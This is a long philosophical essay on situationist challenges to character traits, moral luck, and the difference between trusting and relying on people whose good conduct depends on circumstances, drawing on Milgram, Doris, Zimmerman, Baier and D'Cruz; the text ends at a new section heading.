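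So people were more honest when dishonesty was more profitable, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. But because each employee received only one wallet, the study can't show whether a receptionist who returned it would also file an honest tax return. And about half the employees who received a wallet with $13 didn't contact the owner.

Neither study refutes situationism. Doris accepts that people often help strangers, and he cites staged emergencies in which nearly everyone did. He claims that whether they help depends heavily on the situation. The wallet results support a modest version of this claim, since adding $13 changed the rate by 11 percentage points, far less than the shift Isen and Levin reported for a dime.

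### From inconsistent conduct to local traits

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments like these to attack a traditional view of virtue, which goes back to Aristotle. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, explains that on this view an honest person has the thoughts, desires and feelings appropriate to honesty, and responds honestly because of them across many kinds of situation. Honesty of this sort is a global trait. Harman and Doris argue that if most people had global traits, their conduct would be fairly consistent across situations. Since trivial changes of situation affect conduct so much, they conclude that most people don't have such traits.

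Harman goes further. In Upton's account, he argues that there is no empirical basis for believing in character traits at all, and that people should change their surroundings instead of trying to become more virtuous. Doris doesn't deny that people have traits. In his 1998 article, he makes the following claims:

- Differences in how people behave owe more to their situations than to differences in their dispositions.
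- The evidence counts against traits that reliably withstand pressure from the situation, though a person may behave consistently over time in very similar situations.
- One person can combine good and bad dispositions, such as honesty in one kind of situation and dishonesty in another.

Doris thinks people instead have local traits, which appear reliably only in a narrow kind of situation. His example is a person who always helps pick up dropped papers after finding a dime and never otherwise. On this view, a friend can seem to have a steady character because her life keeps putting her in similar situations, and because other people see only some of them.

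Doris admits in *Moral Character, Moral Behavior* that most of the helping experiments observed a single act by each person, so they provide no direct evidence of how consistent anyone is. He instead infers that people will probably help inconsistently, because situations strongly affect helping and ordinary life exposes people to many different situations.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose that the table gave the true rates for a whole town, and that 80% of its men would help the man in the cast on a quiet street but only 15% would do so near the mower. At most 15% would then help in both places, so at least 65% would help on the quiet street but not near the mower. The experiment can't identify these men, and with 20 people in each group the 65% figure could be quite inaccurate, but a large gap between randomly formed groups does imply that many individuals would act differently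 in the two situations.

The lawnmower result does not imply that people have no stable differences. As with Milgram's participants, each man might have a fixed breaking point, and the three who stopped near the mower would then be among the most helpful in any situation. "Consistent" can mean that a person does the same thing in different situations, or that she stays more honest or helpful than most other people. Hartshorne and May's correlations measure the second kind of consistency. An employer who relies on a bookkeeper has more reason to care whether she acts honestly in every situation than whether she stays more honest than most people.

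If people differed stably in helpfulness, we might expect personality tests to predict who helps. Doris reviews attempts to show that they do and finds the results mixed. Measures of religious outlook did not predict which seminarians would stop, and measures of social responsibility and several other traits did not predict who would help in the seizure experiment. Some other measures did predict helping. In one study, people who cared a lot about esteem were more likely than people who cared a lot about safety to help someone who had dropped an armful of books.

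The failures to find a correlation between personality and helping prove less than Doris suggests. If a personality score correlated with helping at 0.2, researchers would need nearly 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. With 40 people, as in the seminary experiment, the chance is roughly one in four. An experiment that small could detect the large effect of hurry, but it would usually miss a weak effect of personality.

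### Did the experiments test virtue?

The philosophers Rachana Kamtekar and Julia Annas reply that Harman and Doris misunderstand virtue by treating it as a habit of behaving in a certain way. A virtuous person also thinks about what to do and acts for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* similarly says that courage includes recognising when it is reasonable to stand one's ground in battle. A soldier who stays in one battle and retreats from another may have shown the same courage in both.

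Perhaps some of the late seminarians were like this soldier. Darley and Batson point out that the experimenter was relying on them to arrive on time, and that some seemed anxious after passing the man. They suggest that conflict explains the failure to stop better than callousness does. Doris finds it hard to believe that the students felt much obligation to someone they had just met, who was paying them $2.50 in all. The obligation does seem weak, but a student could have overestimated it in the few seconds he had to decide.

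Other late students don't seem to have weighed anything up. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them recalled the man as someone who might have needed help, but many hadn't realized this as they passed him. Doris uses this against philosophers who say that virtue is a way of seeing what matters in a situation, even if one doesn't always act on it. If being a few minutes late can stop a person from seeing that someone needs help, then this way of seeing isn't reliable either. The men who walked past the person in the cast while the mower was running may also have failed to see that help was needed.

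Kamtekar and Annas's reply is therefore convincing only where the change in situation gives people a reason to act differently. A promise to be somewhere on time is a weak reason to hurry, but a lawnmower running nearby is not a reason to ignore an injured man, and neither is the lack of a dime in a coin return.

Other defenders of virtue accept the results and say that true virtue has always been rare. Tully notes that this worries many people, because it makes virtue an ideal that only a few can reach. Doris adds that it gives up much of what made the theory attractive, which was its promise to explain how real people behave and how they might improve. He also points out in his book that the experiments required ordinary decency rather than heroism, since people only had to pick up papers or ask whether a man was all right. These defenders concede the main point for somebody deciding whom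 to rely on, because their view implies that most candidates will lack true virtue.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objects that the experiments measured the wrong thing. A child who lies to keep a classmate out of trouble may think of it as loyalty, and a child who takes coins from an empty room may think that nobody owns them. If the researchers count both as failures of honesty, a child who follows her own idea of honesty perfectly will look inconsistent. Sreenivasan wants researchers to use situations that clearly call for the trait and that participants see the same way the researchers do. He also doubts that a single performance shows whether someone has a trait, because good people sometimes act badly.

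This objection seriously weakens the evidence from the correlation of 0.2, which might well have been higher if Hartshorne and May had tested only plain cases of honesty and dishonesty. It is less useful to someone who has to rely on others. An employer needs to know whether his money will be there when he needs it. If his bookkeeper takes some because she sincerely regards it as a loan, he is missing the money even though her idea of honesty may be consistent.

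Christian Miller, another philosopher, argues that most people have "mixed traits", which affect their conduct in many kinds of situation but are neither virtues nor vices. A person might be more inclined to help when she feels guilty or cheerful, and less inclined when she fears embarrassment. In *Character Traits, Social Psychology and Impediments to Helping Behavior*, Miller (2010) replies to Harman and Doris by pointing to such obstacles to helping. The student who sits quietly in the smoke may care about fires as much as anyone, but does not want to look foolish in front of two calm strangers.

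Miller's theory fits the experiments well, perhaps too well, because it allows mood, guilt and embarrassment to push behaviour in different directions, and so can explain almost any result after the fact. It also implies that people are usually wrong when they call someone honest or cruel. Westra, in *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment*, argues that the evidence contradicts one of the theory's key predictions, and that people's judgements of someone's character converge on real psychological features of that person. Such agreement is good evidence that people differ in some stable way. If the judges all know the person from the same office, however, they may be agreeing only about that person's conduct at work.

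### Stable averages and unpredictable acts

The psychologist William Fleeson reconciles stable character with changeable conduct by treating a trait as a distribution of behaviour. A talkative person is sometimes silent and a quiet person sometimes talks a lot, but over several weeks the talkative person talks more on average, and each person's average changes little from week to week. Likewise, an honest person would be someone who usually acts honestly but occasionally lapses.

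The same low correlation that makes a single act hard to predict is compatible with a very stable average. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how reliable a long test is, shows how. If conduct in any two situations correlates at *r*, then the average over *k* situations has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here means the expected correlation between people's averages over those situations and their averages over another *k* situations of the same sort. With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 25, the formula gives 5 / 5.8, or about 0.86. Averages over many situations are more reliable because each act reflects both the person's general tendency and the peculiarities of the occasion, and the peculiarities tend to cancel out.

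The table below shows how reliability rises with the number of situations, and how well the average predicts one further act. The second figure is a correlation, equal to the square root of the product of *r* and the reliability.

| Situations observed | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
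| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The correlation between the average of a person's recorded acts and one new act can't exceed about 0.45, however long the record, because even the person's true average would account for only 20% of the variation in single acts.

Suppose that a firm's employees behave honestly in 80% of the situations that tempt them, and that conduct in any two situations correlates at 0.2. An employee who is one standard deviation more honest than average will behave honestly about 98% of the time, and one who is one standard deviation less honest about 62% of the time. Over 25 temptations, the first can expect to give in about once or not at all, and the second nine or ten times. An employer should take this difference into account when hiring. But in any particular situation the less honest employee will still probably behave well, and her average doesn't show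 which situations will be the exceptions.

High reliability in this sense doesn't make someone reliable in the ordinary sense. A person who cheats in 38% of situations, year after year, has a very stable average. The formula also assumes that the new situations are of the same sort as the old ones and that every pair of situations is equally closely related. The second assumption failed for Hartshorne and May's children, whose conduct was more alike on two tests with answer keys than on two different kinds of test. Twenty-five observations of a bookkeeper under audit would therefore give a good estimate of her average conduct under audit, but a much less certain estimate of her conduct when she isn't being audited.

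### Between global and local traits

On this evidence, Harman's claim that there is no basis for believing in character traits is too strong. Even a correlation of 0.2 between different tests of honesty implies lasting differences between people, which become important over many occasions. Doris's more limited claim holds up better. Few people seem to have traits so robust that we could use them to predict with confidence how those people will act in any situation. The evidence that trivial changes have large effects is less secure, because its most striking example, the dime experiment, is also the least trustworthy. Being late, a loud noise and the calm of other bystanders are more plausible influences, although the experiments on them were small.

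Local traits fit people's inconsistency, but Doris leaves open how narrow they should be. A trait that covers only situations identical in every detail can't be used to predict anything, because no situation recurs exactly. If it covers a broad class, such as "situations at work", it may include changes that alter the person's conduct. Useful traits lie somewhere in between, and finding them requires knowing which differences between situations matter. These can be hard to foresee; few people would have expected a lawnmower to matter before Mathews and Canon tested one.

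## Should people be judged by what they would have done in other circumstances?

When Milgram had someone else work the switches, 37 of 40 volunteers went along to 450 volts. Only 4 of 40 went that far after two other teachers quit. The volunteers didn't choose which version of the experiment they took part in. If the two groups were alike, about 33 of the 36 people who refused in the second version would have gone to the end in the first, so they owed much of their better record to the luck of which version they were given.

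Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of luck should affect how we judge people. Their arguments are mostly about whether people deserve blame or credit, which is a different question from whom to rely on.

### The control principle

Most people stop blaming a woman for stepping on their toes when they learn that somebody pushed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses this example to support the control principle, that we may morally assess people only for what depends on factors under their control. It adds the corollary that we shouldn't judge two people differently if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.

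The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, pointed out how much of ordinary moral judgement breaks this principle. He described four kinds of luck:

- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, such as whether a pedestrian happens to be in the path of a reckless driver.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the moral tests a person happens to face.
- Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's temperament and abilities.
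- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does, which brings in the old problem of free will.

If we set aside everything that luck has influenced, there is hardly anything left to judge. Nagel says that the area of real agency seems to shrink to an "extensionless point". He offers no solution. He thinks it would be too easy to conclude that the control principle is false, because each time we notice a new way in which someone lacked control, that lack seems to matter.

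Nagel's main example of circumstantial luck is a concentration camp officer who might never have harmed anyone if the Nazis had not come to power. Another man lived peacefully in Argentina after leaving Germany on business in 1930, but might have become such an officer if he had stayed. Nagel says we blame the officer and not the emigrant, because we judge people for what they do and not just for what they would have done.

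None of this excuses the officer. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Luck of Oskar Groening*, the philosopher Roger Crisp discusses Groening, who counted the money taken from prisoners at Auschwitz. The rise of the Nazis was bad luck for Groening, but Crisp holds him responsible for knowingly taking part in genocide. Crisp adds that if he would have done the same in Groening's place, his own character is no better than Groening's, although his actual conduct is better. The hard question is therefore whether we should judge the emigrant as harshly as the officer.

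### Letting luck count

One answer is that luck changes what people deserve. Hartman defends this view in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility* with Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of two judges. Both would freely take a bribe, but only one is ever offered one, and he takes it. Hartman thinks the judge who took the bribe deserves more blame.

This seems unfair to him, since the other judge is no more honest. Hartman replies that we can hold both judges to the same standard, by which people deserve praise or blame only for what actually happens. The judge who was never offered a bribe has done nothing to be blamed for. An opponent who says the offer is irrelevant to what the judges deserve needs an argument, because that is the point in dispute. Hartman's reply shows that we can treat the judges differently without being inconsistent, but it probably won't satisfy someone who minds that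 one judge escaped blame only because nobody tempted him.

Hanna (2012) argues in *Moral Luck Defended* that the corollary about comparisons doesn't follow from the control principle, and that we should give it up. The bribed judge could have refused, so the principle allows us to blame him, but it doesn't obviously require us to blame his colleague just as much.

Philip Swenson has tried to show that circumstantial luck is fairer than it looks. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Alice finds a drowning child and rescues him, while Claire walks along the same river and finds nobody. Suppose that Alice had a 90% chance of making the rescue, for which she would deserve 10 units of praise, and that she would have deserved 90 units of blame for failing to make it. Her expected desert on finding the child was

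0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0,

which is the same as Claire's. Alice ended up with more credit, but finding the child gave her no unfair advantage, because she also risked a great deal of blame.

The sum works only if praise and blame are in the right proportion. For someone with a 10% chance of making the rescue, the blame for failing would have to be one-ninth of the praise for succeeding. Crisp, whose idea Swenson is developing, accepts something like this, since he thinks it is less wrong to fail when doing the right thing is harder. But the rescue may be unlikely only because the person is callous, which is a strange reason to blame him less.

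### Equal blame for the man who never fired

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman keeps the control principle and accepts its consequences. He compares two assassins, George and Georg. George shoots and kills his target. Georg would have done the same, but a truck blocks his line of sight. Zimmerman says that George is responsible for more than Georg is, including a death, but that the two are equally blameworthy. In his terms, luck affects the *scope* of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) but not its *degree* (how much praise or blame the person deserves).

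Georg at least intended to kill somebody. The emigrant in Argentina never planned to run a camp, so there seems to be nothing to blame him for. Zimmerman agrees that the scope of the emigrant's responsibility is zero, but says he is still as blameworthy as the officer, because he would freely have done the same things in the same circumstances. Some critics reply that nobody can be responsible without being responsible *for* something. Zimmerman means that the emigrant's moral record is worse because of what he would have done, even though he never did it.

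### Doubt about what people would have done

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, also hold that luck makes no difference to how blameworthy people are, and they concentrate on explaining why it seems to. In their example, Green and White are both determined to kill Orange, and Green does it first. When Green says that White is just as bad, White can answer that nobody will ever know for sure. Enoch and Marmor think this doubt explains most of our reluctance to blame White as much as Green. We can be confident about what Green was willing to do because he did it, and no evidence about White could be quite as good.

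As further evidence, Enoch and Marmor point out that we condemn people more readily the closer they come to acting. We think worse of White than of someone who might have collaborated with the Nazis if he had lived in Germany. Neither of them did anything, so the difference would be puzzling if only actual deeds counted. It makes sense if we are judging what people would have done, because someone who nearly acts gives us better evidence of that. Enoch and Marmor admit there are other explanations. People who come close to acting have usually made plans and preparations, and we may be blaming them for those.

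They also distinguish being blameworthy from being a suitable target for punishment, anger or public condemnation. The same distinction applies to praise. Debbie risks her life to save a drowning child. Edward would have done the same, but he wasn't on the beach. Even if we knew this about Edward, we would have good reason to celebrate only Debbie, because people can learn from what she did. This doesn't show that she deserves more praise than he does.

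Some experiments support this approach in cases of resultant luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, who asked people about pairs of stories that differed only in their outcomes. Most people who compared the two stories blamed both agents equally. People who saw only one story blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, but almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent. These studies don't show whether people would treat the officer and the emigrant alike.

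Doubt about what people would have done can't fully explain circumstantial luck, however. Hanna imagines Jenny, who grew up in an isolated and peaceful society and never developed the traits she would need to resist a tyrant. Hanna stipulates that Jenny would collaborate if she found herself in something like Nazi Germany, so there is no doubt about what she would do, yet she doesn't seem as guilty as a real collaborator. Similarly, if the obedience experiments show that almost everyone will assist while someone else gives the shocks, there is little doubt about what any one person would do, but hardly anyone concludes that nearly all of us are as guilty as those who did assist.

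Enoch and Marmor can answer that some of our intuitions are mistaken. They say that we must give up any intuition they can't explain away, and they think this is reasonable if it lets us keep the control principle. The details of Zimmerman's view make it clearer how much we would have to give up.

### Is nearly everyone guilty?

Zimmerman himself says that his view "opens up the floodgates", because people would deserve praise and blame for whatever they would freely do in any possible circumstances. Hartman gives the example of mild-mannered Sandra, who would have organised the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people if her life had been utterly different. On Zimmerman's view, she is as blameworthy as someone who has committed genocide. Likewise, Job, a janitor who in some other life would have become a chemist and cured cancer, deserves as much praise as if he had cured it. Hartman argues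 that, since there are infinitely many possible circumstances, each of us would probably be infinitely praiseworthy and infinitely blameworthy.

Averaging everything a person would do, instead of adding it up, may avoid the infinity. But an average needs weights. If likelier circumstances count for more, the judgment again depends on luck, because nobody controls how likely she is to meet a tyrant or a drowning child. It is also unclear what it would mean to count all circumstances equally when there are infinitely many.

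Rik Peels also wants to keep luck out of moral responsibility, but he counts something as luck only if it could easily have turned out otherwise. No small change would have led Sandra to mass murder, so it isn't luck that she never committed it, and she deserves no blame for it.

Hartman replies with the case of Ben, an ordinary man whose parents could easily have boarded a plane that went on to crash. If they had died, he would have killed several people who worked for the airline. His parents are alive and he has never hurt anybody, but on Peels's view he is to blame for what he would have done. Milgram's results suggest that many people are like Ben. An advertisement or a letter was enough to bring ordinary men to the shock machine. Even allowing for those who doubted the shocks were real, many people may be only a small change in circumstances away from serious wrongdoing.

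Hanna's best counterexample is Jimmy, who has promised his wife to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids doing that. It seems wrong to call him as blameworthy as a man who breaks his promise, since he is working hard to keep it. A defender of Zimmerman could say that only circumstances outside a person's control should count, and Jimmy can control whether he drives past. But then if the restaurant closed down, he could no longer choose whether to drive past while it was open, and he would become as blameworthy as a man who breaks his promise.

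Zimmerman can consistently accept all this and say that our everyday judgements leave out most of what people deserve. But if nearly everyone deserves blame for terrible things, it is hard to see how we could use that knowledge, and the emigrant's guilt no longer distinguishes him from his neighbours.

### Is there a fact about what he would have done?

Zimmerman's view also depends on there being a fact about what Georg would have done if the truck had not been in the way. Some philosophers think an action is free only if nothing beforehand settles whether the person will do it. If they are right, Georg could have had exactly the same past and intentions and still lowered his rifle at the last moment. It is then hard to see what could make it true that he *would* have fired, since he might not have.

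The difficulty is smaller for those who think that people can act freely even if earlier events determine what they do. Georg's character and the laws of nature might determine what he would have done, if the circumstances are described in enough detail. Zimmerman leaves open which account of freedom is right. Hartman argues that if there are no facts about what people would have done in other circumstances, but luck still can't affect what people deserve, then they deserve praise or blame for at most a tiny fraction of what they do.

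In reply, Zimmerman turns to probabilities. If there was a 99% chance that Georg would have fired, he says, then either Georg is 99% as responsible as George, or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Hanna points out that there are two ways to understand this:

- "It is probably true that Georg would have fired" still assumes that there is a fact about what he would have done.
- "Georg would probably have fired" doesn't assume this, but then the two men differ in more than luck. George chose to fire, and Georg might have chosen not to.

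Hanna also asks us to suppose that Georg gets a clear view and decides not to shoot. It is still true that Georg would probably have shot, but he plainly isn't 99% as guilty as George. Hanna finds it absurd to say that Georg was that guilty until he decided, and then cleared himself. I think Hanna is right that a probability is a poor basis for blame, though it is a much better basis for deciding whether to let Georg near the target again.

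### Four citizens

In *Moral luck and moral performance*, Lillehammer imagines four people who differ in whether they would help someone in danger and in whether they ever meet such a person. The table below gives the verdict on each of the four under each answer to Nagel.

| Citizen | Disposition | What happened | If luck changes what people deserve | If luck changes only what they are responsible for | If luck only hides what they deserve |
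|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Would help | Met someone in danger and helped | Praise for helping | Praise for helping | Praise, and reason to celebrate |
| B | Would help | Met nobody in danger | No praise for helping | As much praise as A, but for nothing | As much praise as A, but we can't be as sure |
| C | Would refuse | Met someone in danger and refused | Blame for refusing | Blame for refusing | Blame, and reason to condemn |
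| D | Would refuse | Met nobody in danger | No blame for refusing | As much blame as C, but for nothing | As much blame as C, but we can't be as sure |

The three columns about luck show the verdicts given by Hartman's standard, Zimmerman's view, and Enoch and Marmor's view, in that order. Everyone praises A and blames C, so the dispute is about B and D, who have done nothing good or bad.

Lillehammer thinks luck counts, but he doesn't treat B and D alike. He ranks A highest, then B, then D, then C. A and B have the same admirable disposition, and C and D are equally cold-hearted, but only A has helped anyone and only C has left someone in danger. Lillehammer quotes Hannah Arendt, who wrote that there is "an abyss" between what a criminal did and what others might have done.

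His ranking seems to combine two kinds of judgement. We think less of D than of B because of D's character, and less of C than of D because of what C did. Hartman could accept this ranking and still say that neither B nor D deserves praise or blame for a rescue that never came up.

Lillehammer warns that we should be reluctant to say that someone has a disposition if he has never shown it or anything it developed from. For anyone to tell D from B in real life, D would have to give some sign of his coldness, perhaps by ignoring smaller requests for help.

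### Blame looks back and reliance looks forward

Suppose all four citizens live in the same street and a fire breaks out there next week. If they haven't changed, A and B will help, and C and D will not. We can predict this without settling whether luck affects blame, because D will stay indoors even if Zimmerman is wrong and D deserves no blame.

We praise or blame people for what they have done, or on Zimmerman's view for what they would have done, but we decide whether to rely on them by what we expect them to do. D's neighbours can therefore decline to blame him and still refuse to count on him in an emergency. They also have as much reason to count on B as on A, even if only A deserves a medal. A and B differ only in what happened to them, as two identical copies of an AI system might if they were used in different offices.

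Some work on moral luck already separates what people deserve from what they are likely to do. Enoch and Marmor describe a friend who is always late despite having made every reasonable effort to change. They say you can regret that you can never rely on her to be on time, and even avoid her company on some occasions, but you shouldn't condemn her. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked why an attempted crime should earn less punishment when the criminal "may be equally dangerous and equally wicked" as one who succeeded. Hart lists danger, which concerns what the criminal is likely to do next, separately from wickedness, which concerns what he deserves.

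In a later paper, David Enoch connects prediction and moral judgement more closely. He argues that we have reason to care about how well people choose, whatever the outcome, partly because this predicts their future behaviour better than the outcome does. If he is right, prediction is part of the point of moral judgement. But it doesn't follow that people deserve whatever we can predict of them. A friend who can't help being late is easy to predict, and Enoch thinks that nobody should condemn her.

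The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers of moral luck focus mainly on responsibility, blame and praise, and they seldom ask whom we should rely on. Using their cases to answer that question goes beyond what they have argued. Hartman's defence of moral luck, for example, shows at most that D has nothing to answer for. It doesn't support trusting D because he has never let anyone down.

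Blaming someone also takes more evidence than deciding not to rely on him. It would be unfair to blame somebody on a guess, so when we are unsure what he would have done, we can withhold blame. But someone who needs help can't always wait until he is sure. So few men helped the man in the cast while the lawnmower was running that he would have been foolish to count on the next passer-by, though he had no grounds for thinking badly of any particular man who had not yet come down the street. A 99% chance that Georg would have fired may not make him a murderer, but a bodyguard who knew of it would be right to keep him away.

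Refusing to rely on someone can still hurt him. If D applies to be a lifeguard and the pool turns him down, he loses a job over something he has never done, and it may feel to him like a punishment. But the pool is protecting swimmers, so it should change its mind if it finds good evidence that he would now help, whatever he deserves for the past. C might also become reliable, but he would still deserve blame for the person he left in danger.

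A prediction about D also depends on where he works. Suppose a hotel hires him as a night porter for 200 nights a year, and a guest needs rescuing on one night in 2,000. His chance of facing an emergency is about 10% in his first year and 63% over ten years. Until one happens, his record will be as good as B's would have been in the same job.

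## Can you trust someone whose good conduct depends on the situation?

Whether we can trust people whose good conduct varies with their circumstances depends partly on what we mean by "trust". In everyday speech, "trust" and "rely on" often mean the same thing, but most philosophers who write about trust separate them. A hotel guest can rely on the night porter to hand over her key even if he would stay in his office during a fire, but she would hardly say that she trusted him with her life.

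### Reliance and trust

People can go on relying on others after they have stopped trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier imagines shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food in their local shop. They no longer trust the other customers, but they may have nowhere else to buy food, so they rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, and it leaves the person who trusts open to harm she doesn't expect.

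Trust and reliance also differ when someone doesn't do what was expected. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Baier says that if he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down.

The bookkeeper's employer thinks she is honest, but he is depending on her fear of the auditors, much as the shoppers depend on the poisoner's fear of the guards. If he learned the truth and kept the audits going, he would stop trusting her but could still rely on her.

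Trust must be more than reliance on someone's good will because, as the philosopher Richard Holton pointed out, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. On Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out, trusting someone involves a "participant stance". This means treating her as responsible for what she does and being ready to feel betrayed if she fails. Holton gives the example of two people learning to climb together. One of them can take either the rope or his partner's hand. He may think them equally reliable, but only taking her hand moves their relationship forward.

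Another philosopher, Katherine Hawley, thinks that trust also requires commitment, so that to trust someone is to rely on them to do what they have a commitment to do. Hawley's partner might come to rely on her to make dinner every night, and regard her as a responsible adult, but he would have no reason to feel betrayed if she stopped, because she never committed herself to cooking. *Demoralising Trust* defends a related view, partly because people often trust others without assessing their moral qualities. Here, too, to trust someone is to rely on them and take them to have a commitment, so that failure is a betrayal and not only a disappointment.

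These accounts differ on whether a bookkeeper under constant audit is trustworthy. If trustworthiness requires good will, she is not. But Hawley says that a person is trustworthy in some respect if she acts in line with her commitment, whatever her motive, and Margaret Urban Walker counts fear of penalties among the motives a trustworthy person may have. On their accounts the bookkeeper could be trustworthy, at least while the audits continue.

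### Trust in a limited task

Few people trust anyone completely. The usual formula for trust has three places: A trusts B to do X. In Baier's version, A trusts B with something valuable, C, and gives B some discretion in looking after it. She describes a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Even if he meant well, he acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents only asked him to look after the child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Karen Jones objects that the formula leaves out a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines.

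The formula works well for most practical purposes, and it makes limited trust look quite ordinary. The guest can trust the porter with her key without trusting him with her life. But the formula limits what she trusts him to do, not the circumstances in which he has to do it. Looking after her key includes looking after it when he is tired, when another guest shouts at him and when a friend asks to borrow it. If he would hand it to any friend who asked, she can't trust him with it.

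### The situationists' advice

Doris thinks people who want to behave well should worry less about their characters and more about the situations they are about to enter. In his 1998 article, he imagines that a colleague you have long flirted with invites you to dinner while your spouse is out of town. Doris advises you to decline even if you sincerely value fidelity, because you can't be sure you will act on your values "once the candles are lit and the wine begins to flow".

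Doris supports this advice with one of Milgram's surveys, which asked people to predict the strongest shock they would give in his experiment. The average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. In the version of the experiment Doris uses for comparison, participants went to 360 volts on average. The comparison is a little unfair, since the people surveyed had to imagine real shocks, while some participants doubted that the shocks were real. But the gap is so large that it would be rash to treat anyone's confidence in their own decency as a safeguard.

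The philosopher Maria Merritt extends the advice to a person's social surroundings. Followers of Aristotle expect virtuous people to go on acting well without support from others, which Merritt calls the "motivational self-sufficiency of character". She thinks the experiments show that this is too much to hope for. Good conduct can still be stable, but partly because other people expect it. Someone who wants to stay honest should therefore pay attention to what the people around her expect. Alfano, in *Character as Moral Fiction*, similarly holds that there is no virtue without social reinforcement.

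Doris's advice is sensible for someone thinking about her own temptations, but applying it to friends, colleagues and babysitters may have greater drawbacks.

### D'Cruz's objection

D'Cruz (2015), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, accepts the situationists' psychology for the sake of argument and asks what it would be like to live by it. He concludes that a consistent situationist could not trust anyone:

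1. If small changes of situation can alter people's conduct, relying on them is risky. A situationist therefore has reason to hedge, which means protecting herself in advance in case they fail.
2. To trust someone is to leave oneself open to that person's failure, so people who hedge are not trusting.
3. Trust also requires a belief that the other person is capable of behaving reliably across different situations, and a situationist doesn't believe this of people in general.

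In D'Cruz's main example, Ingrid has promised her dinner guests macaroons, and Seth promises her that he won't touch the last few in the refrigerator. On her way home, she buys ice cream in case he has eaten them. D'Cruz takes this as a good sign that she doesn't trust Seth. She thinks he either is too weak-willed to keep his promise or doesn't care enough about keeping it.

A situationist might reply that Ingrid only needs Seth to have the right local trait. On this view, he has always come through when she was entertaining, so she can expect him to do so tonight. D'Cruz calls this substitute for trust "s-trust" and thinks it is much weaker than ordinary trust limited to a particular task. Seth might let her down if the temptation is an especially delicious macaroon, if his blood sugar is low or if one of the guests reminds him of his mother. Nobody could list all such exceptions beforehand,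 and Seth himself may not know them.

D'Cruz also thinks that s-trust leaves no room for betrayal. If Ingrid believes that people aren't built to be consistent, she can be disappointed when Seth eats the macaroons, as she might be when her lottery number doesn't come up. But she can't reasonably resent it, because she never thought he could meet the standard he missed. She would also have no reason to feel grateful if he resisted, because she would put it down to a helpful situation.

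At the end of the paper, D'Cruz suggests that believing in situationism may make people less trustworthy. A trustworthy person gives a lot of weight to the thought "she is counting on me". If Seth knows that Ingrid always has a second dessert in reserve, the thought becomes less urgent, because she isn't really counting on him. People may also try less hard to keep a commitment if they doubt they can. A customer whom a shopkeeper watches for no reason may come to resent it and then behave in ways that justify suspicion. Rachel Cohon and D'Cruz argue in *Promises and Consistency* (2017) that anyone who accepts situationism can't make a promise in good faith.

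D'Cruz admits that his remarks about people becoming less trustworthy are speculative, and people could instead become more trustworthy. Someone who knows how easily she might give in can take precautions, as Doris recommends. Most spouses would probably feel safer with a partner who turned down the dinner than with one who went, confident in his own fidelity.

### Is a local trait enough?

D'Cruz accepts that trust can have exceptions. He says you can trust a friend's discretion except when the friend has been drinking. He rejects only trust with a long list of odd exceptions that nobody can identify in advance, so his argument depends on how long and how odd the list is.

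He bases his account of the list partly on the dime experiment, which is weak evidence. A sensible person can allow for more plausible influences, such as being in a hurry or hearing loud noise, once she knows about them, but there may well be others that nobody has tested.

D'Cruz considers the reply that local traits might be broader and easier to recognise than Doris's examples suggest, so that a situationist could plan her life around them. He answers that she couldn't always avoid the situations in which a trait fails, and that her theory would lose much of what made it distinctive. The first point is a real difficulty. The second matters to situationists but not to Ingrid, who only needs to know whether Seth will leave the macaroons alone.

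The third step of the argument also relies on a hasty inference from what people do to what they can do. Some people refused to go on in every version of Milgram's experiment, and the results don't settle whether those who obeyed could have refused too. If Seth was able to resist and didn't, Ingrid can still feel betrayed, however many other people would have eaten the macaroons. D'Cruz's argument is stronger when the situation stops people from noticing that anything is at stake, as it did with some of the hurried seminarians, because it is harder to blame somebody for ignoring a need he didn't see.

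Dependence on the situation is not always a fault. On trust-responsive theories, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a strong reason to come through, so her conduct should vary with the situation. If Ingrid phones to say that her guests have cancelled and Seth can have the macaroons, he can eat them and be no less trustworthy. This dependence threatens trust when a person's conduct varies with things that give her no reason to act differently, such as a noise in the street or the absence of anyone who might catch her.

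Philip Pettit described a less flattering mechanism in 1995, in which people often prove reliable when others trust them because they want to be well thought of. D'Cruz replies that if this motive were strong enough, it would give people much of the consistency that situationists deny, but nobody would owe them gratitude for it. That seems a minor drawback. Parents would like a babysitter to care about their child, but they would take some comfort from knowing that she also cares what they think of her. The motive has a serious limit, because it gives her no reason to behave well when she is sure that nobody will find out.

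### Do safeguards show distrust?

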